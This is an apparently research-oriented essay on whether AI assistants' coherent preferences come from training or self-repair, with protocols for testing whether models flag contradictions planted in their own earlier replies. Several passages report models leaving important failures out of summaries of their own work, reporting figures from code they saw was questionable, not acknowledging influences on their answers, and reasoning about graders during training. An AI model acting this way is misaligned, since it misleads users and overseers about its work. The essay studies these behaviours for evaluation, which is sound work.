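Training might produce a general tendency toward consistency that doesn't weaken with distance from the training topics. Pres and colleagues compare consistency training with instruction tuning, which leaves a model able to follow instructions in formats it never saw, and argue that consistency training may similarly extend beyond the relations and examples it uses. They also raise a possible mechanism as a safety concern. Under enough pressure to be consistent everywhere, it may be more efficient for a model to represent "who I am" and "what I tend to do" once than to learn thousands of separate answers. Such a model could have a transfer ratio near 1 for both hotels and charities, so an experimenter would be wrong to treat equal transfer as a sign of self-repair.

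Current evidence gives little sign that models have a general habit of consistency. Trained opinions carry over only partly to other questions from the same surveys, and larger models do worse on some kinds of logical consistency. But few of these models were trained to be consistent in general, so a future model could be different.

The habit could take two forms, and the frozen copy can help distinguish them. The assistant may have learned to apply the same criteria every time someone asks for a ranking. Circles should then be rare from the start, before any conversation could have prompted a repair, even among charities whose rankings never appeared together. Or it may have learned to find and resolve conflicts in whatever material it is given. Then only the circles that came up in tasks should disappear, and the assistant's own revision may have removed them, even though training supplied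 the habit. Even transfer is compatible with both forms, so comparing circles the assistant encountered with those it did not is more informative than the transfer ratio.

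## Comparing base models, checkpoints and post-trained models

A base model learns to imitate millions of authors who disagree with one another. Voting theory gives a reason to expect such a model to contradict itself, even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors have written about the three charities, and each ranks them consistently.

| Author | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
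|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that follows the majority on each comparison will have the same circular preferences as the March assistant, though none of the three does. This is a discursive dilemma, in which people with consistent views vote on connected questions one at a time and their majorities contradict each other.

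Most disagreements among authors don't produce a cycle. If three authors each ranked three options at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle about 5.6% of the time, and for a very large crowd the figure is about 8.8%. Deciding each pairwise comparison by coin flip produces a cycle 25% of the time. So a base model with a cycle rate near 25% is more likely to be answering at random than imitating authors with consistent rankings.

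### Models trained on simulated societies

Betz and Richardson (2022) tested this explanation in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, before chat assistants became common. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 objects and wrote short arguments about that ranking in an invented language with two relations that work like "taller than" and "shorter than". Betz and Richardson then trained a small language model from scratch on each society's 101,000 texts.

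To find out what a model believed, they hid the relation in a sentence and read the probability that the model gave to each way of filling the gap. Where most authors had expressed a view, the model's confidence closely matched the share of authors who held it. They then took sets of three sentences that cannot all be true. If x₁ and x₂ are the model's two lowest confidences in the set, its beliefs are consistent only if

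x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

In the charity example, all three confidences would be about 0.67, so their sum would exceed the limit by a third. Some of the trained models violated up to one in five of these constraints. Models violated more constraints when the authors' pooled votes also violated more (a correlation of 0.54), as the voting explanation predicts.

Betz and Richardson also reduced the contradictions by training each model on its own text. They prompted the model with sentences to which it already assigned a high probability, had it generate what followed, and trained it on the resulting text for 600 steps. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed strongly and expressed only some of their views, violations fell from roughly 15% to below 4%. The same procedure with texts from the original corpus produced no comparable improvement. The models' own texts sometimes included conclusions to which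 the models had assigned a low probability, so training on these texts may have made the models' beliefs more consistent with their inferences.

This resembles self-repair because the models' own inferences determined what changed. But the models never had to detect a conflict, and the experimenters did the retraining. Betz and Richardson also leave open whether contradictions in models trained on natural language have the same cause.

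*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to the preferences of current models. Each answer may come from one of several orderings, and pooling the answers can produce a cycle even if none of the orderings contains one. If a base model works like this, an experimenter may find a cycle when putting each of three comparisons in a fresh document, but may not find one when putting all three in a single document written in one voice. Post-training could then remove the cycle just by making one voice dominant.

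### How the comparison works

The experimenter asks several checkpoints from the same pretraining run the same questions and looks for the stage at which coherence appears. Models from different pretraining runs were trained on different text, so the experimenter could not attribute a difference between them to post-training.

If c_k is the cycle rate at the end of stage k, the improvement during that stage is

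g_k = c_{k−1} − c_k

The experimenter needs at least one checkpoint from the end of each training stage, because comparing only the base model with the finished assistant cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. Checkpoints from within a stage also help. For example, if most of the improvement comes in the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the model may only have learned how to answer the questions. Few developers publish such checkpoints, but those for the OLMo-2 family are public, so several of the experiments below use it.

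### When a base model fails the format

A base model continues documents, so when given a question and two labelled options, it may add a third option, write another question or pick a label for reasons unrelated to the content. An experimenter could mistake any of these for incoherent preferences.

Format can have a very large effect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks in several formats, using the same weights each time.

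| Format of the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| A template describing a conversation with an assistant that thinks first | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| The Qwen developers' own mathematics template | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 38.2 |

An experimenter who used only the first format would have concluded that the model could not do mathematics and that any later ability came from post-training.

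A model's failure to handle the question format can also hide incoherence. The base models that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested picked the first option on nearly every question. Averaging over both orders of the options would make such a model look indifferent, with no preference cycles.

One remedy is a few-shot prompt, which puts several answered questions before the real one. The examples should be on unrelated subjects, and the correct answer should appear in each position equally often. Otherwise, the examples might teach the model a preference or a habit of choosing one position. Repeating the test with different examples also helps.

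Reading token probabilities avoids asking the model to write anything. The experimenter takes the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the model assigns to the two labels as the next token, and computes

P(first option) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs between checkpoints, measures preferences this way. It uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, in random order, and fits a Thurstonian model with the same variance for every item. The usual correction for order is still needed, and p₁ + p₂ is worth reporting too. If it is only 0.02, the model gave 98% of its probability to continuations other than the two answers, and the ratio may mean little.

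A stronger control would be a copy of the base model fine-tuned only on answer format. The experimenter would briefly train it to reply with a single label on a task that involves no preferences or ranking, such as naming the option that contains a given word, and then compare its coherence with the assistant's. Asking which of two numbers is larger would be a poor training task because it rewards the model for following a consistent order.

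Here is how these remedies might change a result. The cycle rates are invented.

| Method | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 24% | 3% |
| Few-shot prompt | 10% | 3% |
| Token probabilities | 9% | 3% |
| Format-only fine-tune | 8% | 3% |

Post-training seems to have removed 21 percentage points of incoherence if we use the first row, but 5 if we use the last. Most of the 16-point difference came from the base model's trouble with the format.

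The experimenter also has to check whether the base model has already been trained on chat data. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered questions readily without any template, and they suspect that the pretraining text included questions paired with answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, so they consider it a nearly pure base model. If the pretraining text included chat data, some behavior attributed to ordinary pretraining may come from the kind of data normally used in post-training.

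### Reflection before post-training

Self-repair begins with detecting a conflict, so it matters whether base models can detect one. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, then faulty reasoning that led to a wrong answer, then the word "Wait," for the checkpoint to continue from. The questions came from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

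In one version, another AI system planted the errors, and the checkpoints recovered from at least one error in 231 of the 240 checkpoint-dataset pairs. In the other version, the faulty reasoning was the model's own, and the checkpoints recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 pairs. This is a low bar, since one success among hundreds of questions was often enough. However, the questions about a model's own errors were hard, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had originally answered wrongly.

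The trend with more pretraining is more informative. The table gives correlations with the logarithm of pretraining compute, averaged over the six datasets.

| Measure | Errors planted by another system | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Replies that acknowledge an error | 0.73 | 0.72 |

More pretraining reliably made the checkpoints more likely to acknowledge an error, whoever had made it. It helped them much less in correcting their own errors, and the correlation between pretraining and self-correction ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 across individual datasets. Counting only acknowledgements would therefore overestimate how much the models had improved at self-correction.

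The word "Wait," did some of the work. On one set of mathematics problems, Essential AI also tried no trigger at all, and a trigger that stated "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," fell between the two and closely followed

acc = e · acc_told + (1 − e) · acc_silent

where e is the share of replies that acknowledged an error, acc_told is the accuracy after the explicit statement, and acc_silent is the rate of correct answers that mentioned no error when there was no trigger. So when "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, it did about as well as if it had been told of one. The word is still a hint, and recoveries that depend on it do not count as unprompted flagging.

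Models also recovered without a trigger, and did so more often as pretraining went on. Essential AI counts every correct answer in this setting as reflection, even if the reply does not mention the error. But a model could also reach the correct answer without detecting the error, by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again.

Base models seldom question their own reasoning spontaneously. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B and found spontaneous reflection in 0.6% of its answers. They then inserted reasoning from a fine-tuned model, cut off just before that model had written "wait". With this text inserted, the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of a latent ability. It may also be imitation, because the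 inserted text came from a model that often interrupts itself, and a base model tends to continue in the style it is given.

Larger base models also write passages in which they appear to reconsider their answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce its reasoning model R1-Zero. Some of the base model's answers contained "Aha!" passages, and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

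Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a habit of reflection that began in pretraining. The habit probably comes from text in which people correct themselves, so it is still trained in. These experiments also use problems with a correct answer, which gives the model something to check its work against. Preferences among charities have no correct answer, so a model that can find a mistake in arithmetic may not treat circular preferences as a mistake.

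### Preference coherence in a base model

The published counts of preference cycles described earlier come from post-trained models. The closest test of a base model is a single row in the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, who used GLM-4.5 Base as a baseline. The row below it shows the finished GLM-4.5 with reasoning off.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a reliable trend |
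|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The first column suggests that post-training created most of the model's coherence, but in the second, the base model's choices followed the tiers slightly more often than the finished model's did. A smooth curve without dips also fitted the base model's win rates well, with an average R² of 0.964, compared with 0.932 across all the models.

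Indecision could explain both columns. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing the ladder statement rises by ten percentage points per tier, from 20% at the bottom to 80% at the top. This pattern is coherent, but each win rate is measured from only 20 choices. Chance alone will make the measured rate dip between two neighbouring tiers about one time in five, so over six steps most such curves will fail the strict test. A decisive model, with win rates close to 0 or 1, would rarely fail for this reason. Post-training may therefore have made the model more decisive without changing the order of its preferences.

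The format could also have been a problem. Choices between two tiers of the same ladder would help check this, since a base model that understood the question should usually pick the better tier. Ajayi and colleagues did not report these choices for the base model because they lacked the hardware at the time. Reading the label probabilities from GLM-4.5 Base would remove sampling noise, and repeating that at each stage of post-training would show when the remaining dips disappeared.

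### What post-training adds to values

There is good evidence on when a model acquires the opinions it expresses, which is a separate question from whether its preferences are coherent. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the topic.

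Most of the change in expressed opinions came early in supervised fine-tuning. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration instead. Both shifts matched the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the shifts in opinion were a side effect.

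Preference optimisation usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although two of the three algorithms they tried raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points. They attribute the small effect to standard preference datasets, where the better and worse answers differ mostly in style and seldom in opinion. When they built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposed opinions, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. A different algorithm, PPO, left it unchanged. Earlier training stages can also limit the effect of later ones. In further runs by Liu, Xu and colleagues, some checkpoints with very different final-stage data ended up with the same political leaning.

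*Value Drifts* measured which opinions a model expressed, not whether they agreed with each other. But the WildChat result shows how fine-tuning could reduce contradictions without reconciling any conflicting opinions, since a model that becomes neutral on most topics has fewer positions that could conflict.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) measured consistency directly in base and post-trained versions of five models. They estimated how much weight each model gave to 301 values, first from its choices in everyday dilemmas and then from long answers that began with the arguments it agreed with most. A consistent model would give the values similar weights in both. They also compared long answers to the same questions with each other. The table gives the correlations for two of the model families, including some larger models they tested separately.

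| Model | Choices and long answers, base | Choices and long answers, post-trained | Repeated long answers, base | Repeated long answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Post-training usually helped, but even the best correlation was below 0.5. Model size affected the match between choices and long answers more than post-training did. Going from the 8B to the 70B Llama base model added 0.36, while post-training added 0.22 to the smaller model and 0.04 to the larger one. With only two model families, this is weak evidence that much of the gain comes from pretraining larger models.

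The base models were given three worked examples and the post-trained models were not, so part of the difference could come from the prompt. To check this, Nair and Wang also gave examples to two of the post-trained models. On repeated long answers, Gemma 2 9B still improved with post-training, from about 0.21 to 0.50. For Llama 3 8B, post-training added about 0.08 with two sets of examples and nothing with a third, so the gain is hard to attribute to post-training.

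Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, studied how much a model's priorities change with the situation. They gave Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version the same dilemmas, then repeated them with a demand for an immediate choice. They measured how far each value rose or fell in priority under this pressure, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6.

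| Value | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |

The tuned model was much steadier on the first three values. On the other two, it moved further than the base model and in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and draw no causal conclusion, because it covers only one pair of models. They gave both models the same prompts. A base model that reads about a commander's urgent update may continue it as a war story, which could explain why power rose so much.

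Post-training may also connect abilities that pretraining left separate. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo-2-32B, in which the base model already represented valence (roughly, whether something is good or bad) but its choices hardly depended on it. The dependence emerged during DPO. If coherence develops the same way, a base model could contain a usable ranking of the charities that does not yet guide its choices.

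### Four patterns and what each favours

Suppose the assistant's developers kept a checkpoint from the end of each training stage and measured each one's cycle rate, controlling for format. Suppose they also measured the deployed assistant in June, after three months of use with frozen weights. Four patterns would be especially informative. The rates are invented.

| Pattern | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning | June, same weights |
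|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Step | 12% | 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Slope | 12% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Late | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |

The early pattern suggests that the model inherited its coherence from the pretraining text. But it could also appear if the base model can already work out a consistent answer afresh each time. Asking about invented subjects helps to tell these explanations apart.

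If coherence jumps between one checkpoint and the next, the training stage where the jump occurs probably caused it, either by rewarding consistency directly or through spillover from training for something else. If the jump still appears when developers repeat that stage without any examples that reward consistency, spillover is the better explanation.

If coherence rises gradually across checkpoints, the developers should check whether it rises with reasoning ability. If it does, and turning reasoning off brings the preference cycles back, the model is probably computing the coherence afresh when it answers. Small amounts of spillover from training, added over several checkpoints, would also produce a gradual rise, but turning reasoning off should then make less difference.

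The late pattern is the one we would expect from self-repair in a system with frozen weights. But other changes outside the weights could also produce it, such as the operator rewriting the system prompt or a user putting a ranking into the assistant's memory.

Real models will probably mix these patterns. Reflection on errors increases gradually, starting in pretraining, while expressed opinions shift abruptly early in fine-tuning. For preference cycles, the GLM comparison has only two points, so the change could be gradual or abrupt.

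### Why a checkpoint comparison cannot establish self-repair

Comparing checkpoints can show which training stage caused a change, and repeating that stage with different data can confirm it. The comparison is much weaker evidence that a model repaired itself, because every difference between two checkpoints is a difference in weights. If the charity circle disappears during reinforcement learning, the comparison looks the same whether it was removed by direct reward, spillover or a reinforced decision of the assistant's own. To tell these causes apart, the developers would need to rerun the training with edited transcripts, as in the donation budget example.

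Finding reflection in a base model shows that the model could have detected a conflict, but not whether detecting one changed anything. It therefore doesn't show that later coherence is self-generated.

The comparison is most useful for deciding where to look next. The developers can give the March and June checkpoints the same questions, with no system prompt and an empty memory.

| Circle in the March checkpoint | Circle in the June checkpoint | Where to look for the cause |
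|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Training between March and June |
| Yes | Yes | The June assistant's system prompt, conversations and memory |
| No | No | The March system prompt or memory, or an error in the March measurement |

Self-repair outside the weights is a serious possible explanation only in the middle row. In the first row, the assistant's own reasoning may still have shaped the training, but the evidence for that would be in the training transcripts.

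## Testing whether models flag their own contradictions unprompted

If something outside the weights removed the charity circle, it may have been self-repair, which would have begun when the assistant noticed the conflict. In ordinary use, the assistant might take months to notice one, so an experimenter can plant a contradiction in its earlier output and see whether it points the contradiction out.

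### The protocol and its controls

For the charity assistant, the test has four steps:

1. Build a conversation in which the assistant has already preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, in three replies with other business between them.
2. Give it a task that relies on all three preferences but isn't about consistency, such as drafting a schedule that pays the charities in order of priority.
3. Say nothing about checking, either in the request or in the system prompt.
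4. Record separately whether the assistant notices the conflict, whether it tells the user, and whether it resolves it.

The conflict should take some work to find. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for AI judges, includes a recipe for conflicts of this kind. The assistant shifts a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" in one reply becomes "one of several factors" in a later one, and the wording changes enough that a reader has to compare the two replies to catch it. A circle of three preferences is already hard to spot, because any two of them are compatible.

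The payment schedule has to put the charities in some order, so the assistant will appear to have repaired the contradiction even if it noticed nothing. To find out whether the preferences changed, the experimenter should make three copies of the finished conversation and ask for a different one of the comparisons in each.

It is hard to record whether a model notices a contradiction, because it may notice without showing it in the text. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model as it added three-digit numbers. The classifiers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the model's answer would be wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an internal confidence signal that predicts which errors a model can correct, even where nothing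 in its behaviour does. So an assistant that doesn't mention a contradiction may still carry information about it internally. But a classifier can read information that the model never uses, so accurate predictions don't prove that the model noticed anything.

The experimenter also needs several other versions of each conversation.

| Version | What changes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
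| Consistent text | Replies of the same length on the same subjects, with no conflict | An assistant that raises doubts about everything |
| User's text | The same preferences, stated by the user | A conflict that the assistant can find only in other people's text, or only in its own |
| Another model's text | The same preferences, labelled as another assistant's | Politeness toward the user |
| Request to check | One added sentence asking the assistant to check the earlier replies | A conflict that is too subtle for the assistant to find |

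Attribution matters because labels alone change how models judge text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten models tested scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another's. Six raised scores for their own label and lowered them for other labels, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for other labels.

Planting text creates another problem, because models respond differently to words they didn't write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. The post-trained version predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers, while the base version showed almost no difference. An assistant might therefore flag a planted reply because it doesn't read like its own. This could also explain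 any difference in how often base and post-trained models flag planted replies.

The experimenter can fix this by planting the model's own words. The March assistant gave three circular answers in separate conversations, so the experimenter can copy them into a single conversation. If a model seldom contradicts itself, the experimenter can sample many replies and keep the ones that conflict.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

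A hit is a flag that names the planted contradiction, and a false alarm is a flag on a consistent conversation.

Suppose the assistant flags 40 of 100 contradictory conversations and wrongly flags 10 of 100 consistent ones. A measure called d-prime combines the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z, the inverse of Φ, is the function that converted win rates into utility gaps in the Thurstonian model. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.03. An assistant that flagged both kinds of conversation equally often would score 0, and one that flagged 93% of the contradictory conversations and 7% of the consistent ones would score about 3. With only 100 conversations of each kind, the 95% range for d′ is about 0.6 to 1.4.

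A companion measure, the criterion, captures how reluctant the assistant is to flag anything:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that it tends to stay silent. This table adds two more invented results.

| Version | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, no request to check | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Own text, with a request to check | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.04 | −0.52 |
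| User's text, no request to check | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Asking the assistant to check more than doubled the hits but multiplied the false alarms by five. The assistant became more willing to flag contradictions but no better at telling contradictory conversations from consistent ones. It did become better at telling them apart when the conflict was in the user's text. Counting only hits would wrongly suggest that the request to check helped more than putting the conflict in the user's text.

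If the assistant raises no false alarms, z(F) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total number of conversations.

### Errors that models correct only in the user's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a version of the attribution control on 14 open models without a reasoning mode. Each test had a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In one condition the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the other it was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model could continue from there. If P_own and P_user are the shares of cases in which the model reached the right answer, then

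blind spot = 1 − P_own / P_user

The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models were only about a third as likely to recover from an error in their own reply as from the same error in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could have made most of the missing corrections. Tsui also tested Claude Sonnet 4, with these results:

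| Type of error | Cases | Corrected in the user's text | Corrected in its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial slips | 286 | 99.7% | 42.7% |
| Faulty reasoning planted in school mathematics | 1,313 | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Genuine errors from model-written solutions | 448 | 87.7% | 57.6% |

Sonnet 4 could almost always recognize a trivial error, but it usually did not correct the same error in its own reply. If this carries over to preferences, an assistant could easily find circular preferences in a user's ranking and never mention those in its own.

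Part of the gap may come from the position of the error. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after its own wrong answer. Tsui notes that the design can't vary authorship and position separately. The charity protocol can separate them because the conflict is in finished turns and a new request follows it in every version.

The gap also looks different for errors the models made naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected wrong solutions as if they were the user's work, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, so the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they could have fixed.

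### Recovery from altered reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, interrupted seven models about 100 tokens into a solution. Another model altered the partial solution, such as by changing "1.5" to "15" or multiplication to division. The original model then continued from the altered text without being told about the change or asked to check for errors. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH-500, a harder set.

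| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

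Only QwQ and R1 were marketed as reasoning models, but Llama and Qwen also recovered in more than 40% of cases on GSM8K. In one example, Llama used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then wrote that the problem gave the rate as 1.2 and started the step again. This is close to flagging a contradiction, because the model compared two statements in its context and rejected one of them. In other recoveries, the models corrected the error without mentioning it, and the score includes both kinds.

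QwQ's recovery rate on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when a different model wrote the opening of the solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on the style of the text it is continuing. This is another reason to plant the model's own words, since an experimenter who used text from another source might conclude that QwQ seldom checks its work.

### When detection and correction come apart

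A model can fix a mistake without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their wrong solutions. For each one, Li asked the model whether its solution was correct and, in a separate prompt, asked it to check the solution and correct any errors.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
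| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Haiku corrected almost three times as many solutions as it identified as wrong. Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident when they solve the problem again. GPT-3.5 usually identified the error but usually failed to fix it.

The detection figures are hard to interpret because they cover only wrong solutions. If GPT-3.5 had also called 82% of its correct solutions wrong, it would have shown no ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of zero). Li argues that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because those errors are deeper. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% range for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both weaker models. All three models are now old. Every prompt also asked for a check, so the study doesn't measure unprompted flagging.

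### Results from 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test much closer to the protocol. The testers gave the model a record of coding work, presented as its own, that contained a problem such as a failed test or a missing feature that had been requested. A user then asked for a summary, sometimes praising the work, but did not ask about problems. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

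This is strong evidence that a recent model can report faults in work attributed to it without being asked to check. But the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that added warnings to every summary would score perfectly. Anthropic also notes that the model hadn't written the transcripts and that they were shorter than many of the sessions in which such omissions occur.

Another test in the same document distinguishes noticing a problem from telling the user about it. The models had to report a statistic from data in which a few measurements were broken, using code that handled those measurements badly, for instance by counting them as zero. The models' main failure was to notice that the code was questionable and report the number anyway. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number in this test. In the charity test, the experimenter should therefore read the assistant's reasoning as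 well as its reply, where the developer makes the reasoning available.

Models are much worse at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on trivia and common misconceptions, with a user suggesting an answer. When the suggestion affected their answer, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 did so in 16% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 11%. An assistant that drops one of its preferences might therefore not say so, and might give the wrong reason for dropping that one.

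### Conflicts without a right answer

Like the reflection tests on base models, most of these tests use mistakes that the model can check against arithmetic or a specification. If an assistant's preferences are circular, it might notice the conflict and still have no view on which preference to drop.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing conflicts of this kind. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's side of the conversation and recorded which option the model finally chose. Separately, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

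Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. When the insertion was a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of cases, and recognised the insertion but went along with it in another 4%. Across eight models, the correlation between recognising insertions and moving away from them was only 0.08. All eight moved away far more often when the inserted text opposed their preference than when it supported it, so the conflict itself affected their behaviour.

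So a model can resolve a conflict with its own preferences without mentioning it, and an experimenter who counted only flags would miss this. But returning to a usual preference isn't a revision, because the preference was already in the weights and the inserted text only pushed against it temporarily. The researchers also asked the model who wrote the text, which is a different question from whether its commitments agree.

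No one appears to have published a test that would fill this gap. Such a test would instill conflicting preferences that the model really holds, include no request to check for conflicts, and count false alarms. The March circle would be suitable material.

### When admitting mistakes is a trained habit

Even a high d′ would leave a serious confound, because developers train models to admit mistakes. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it trains all its models to be honest, and that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code go unmentioned. The 3.7% figure may mostly measure how well that training worked. Anthropic believes that its tests of diligence differ significantly from the training data. If so, generalization from honesty training explains those particular reports better than direct reward for them does.

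Tsui shows that a model can learn to correct itself from little training. In five common collections of fine-tuning examples, the median example contained none of the words that usually signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median numbers of these words per example were 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. The tests were mathematical, but more than 98% of the training examples were not. A trained habit of self-correction can therefore extend to subjects that the training left out, so a model that flags its contradictions on such a subject may still have learned to do so from training.

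Trained admissions can also sound better than the judgment behind them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models match texts to the ages of their authors, then told them the correct answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages the researchers read, it was mostly describing its own reasoning. That model described the bias most fluently, but it was also the most affected by it.

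A session may hint that the model should check for contradictions even when nobody asks it to. During training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what a grader would look for, even when the task didn't mention grading. Anthropic found such cases mostly in tasks with implicit cues, such as a bare computer with only one usable application. A conversation with a planted contradiction should therefore look like ordinary use, and the experimenter should treat a flag as prompted if the model's reasoning before it mentions a grader.

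Asking the model about its motives is unlikely to help, because training might have produced both its answers and any doubts it expresses about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern in welfare interviews was whether its reports about itself were valid, given that they might have come from training.

### Flags that would still count as evidence

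A model trained to flag its contradictions can still be repairing them on its own, but the training makes a flag weaker evidence of self-repair. Some patterns of flagging are harder to explain as a style that training rewarded.

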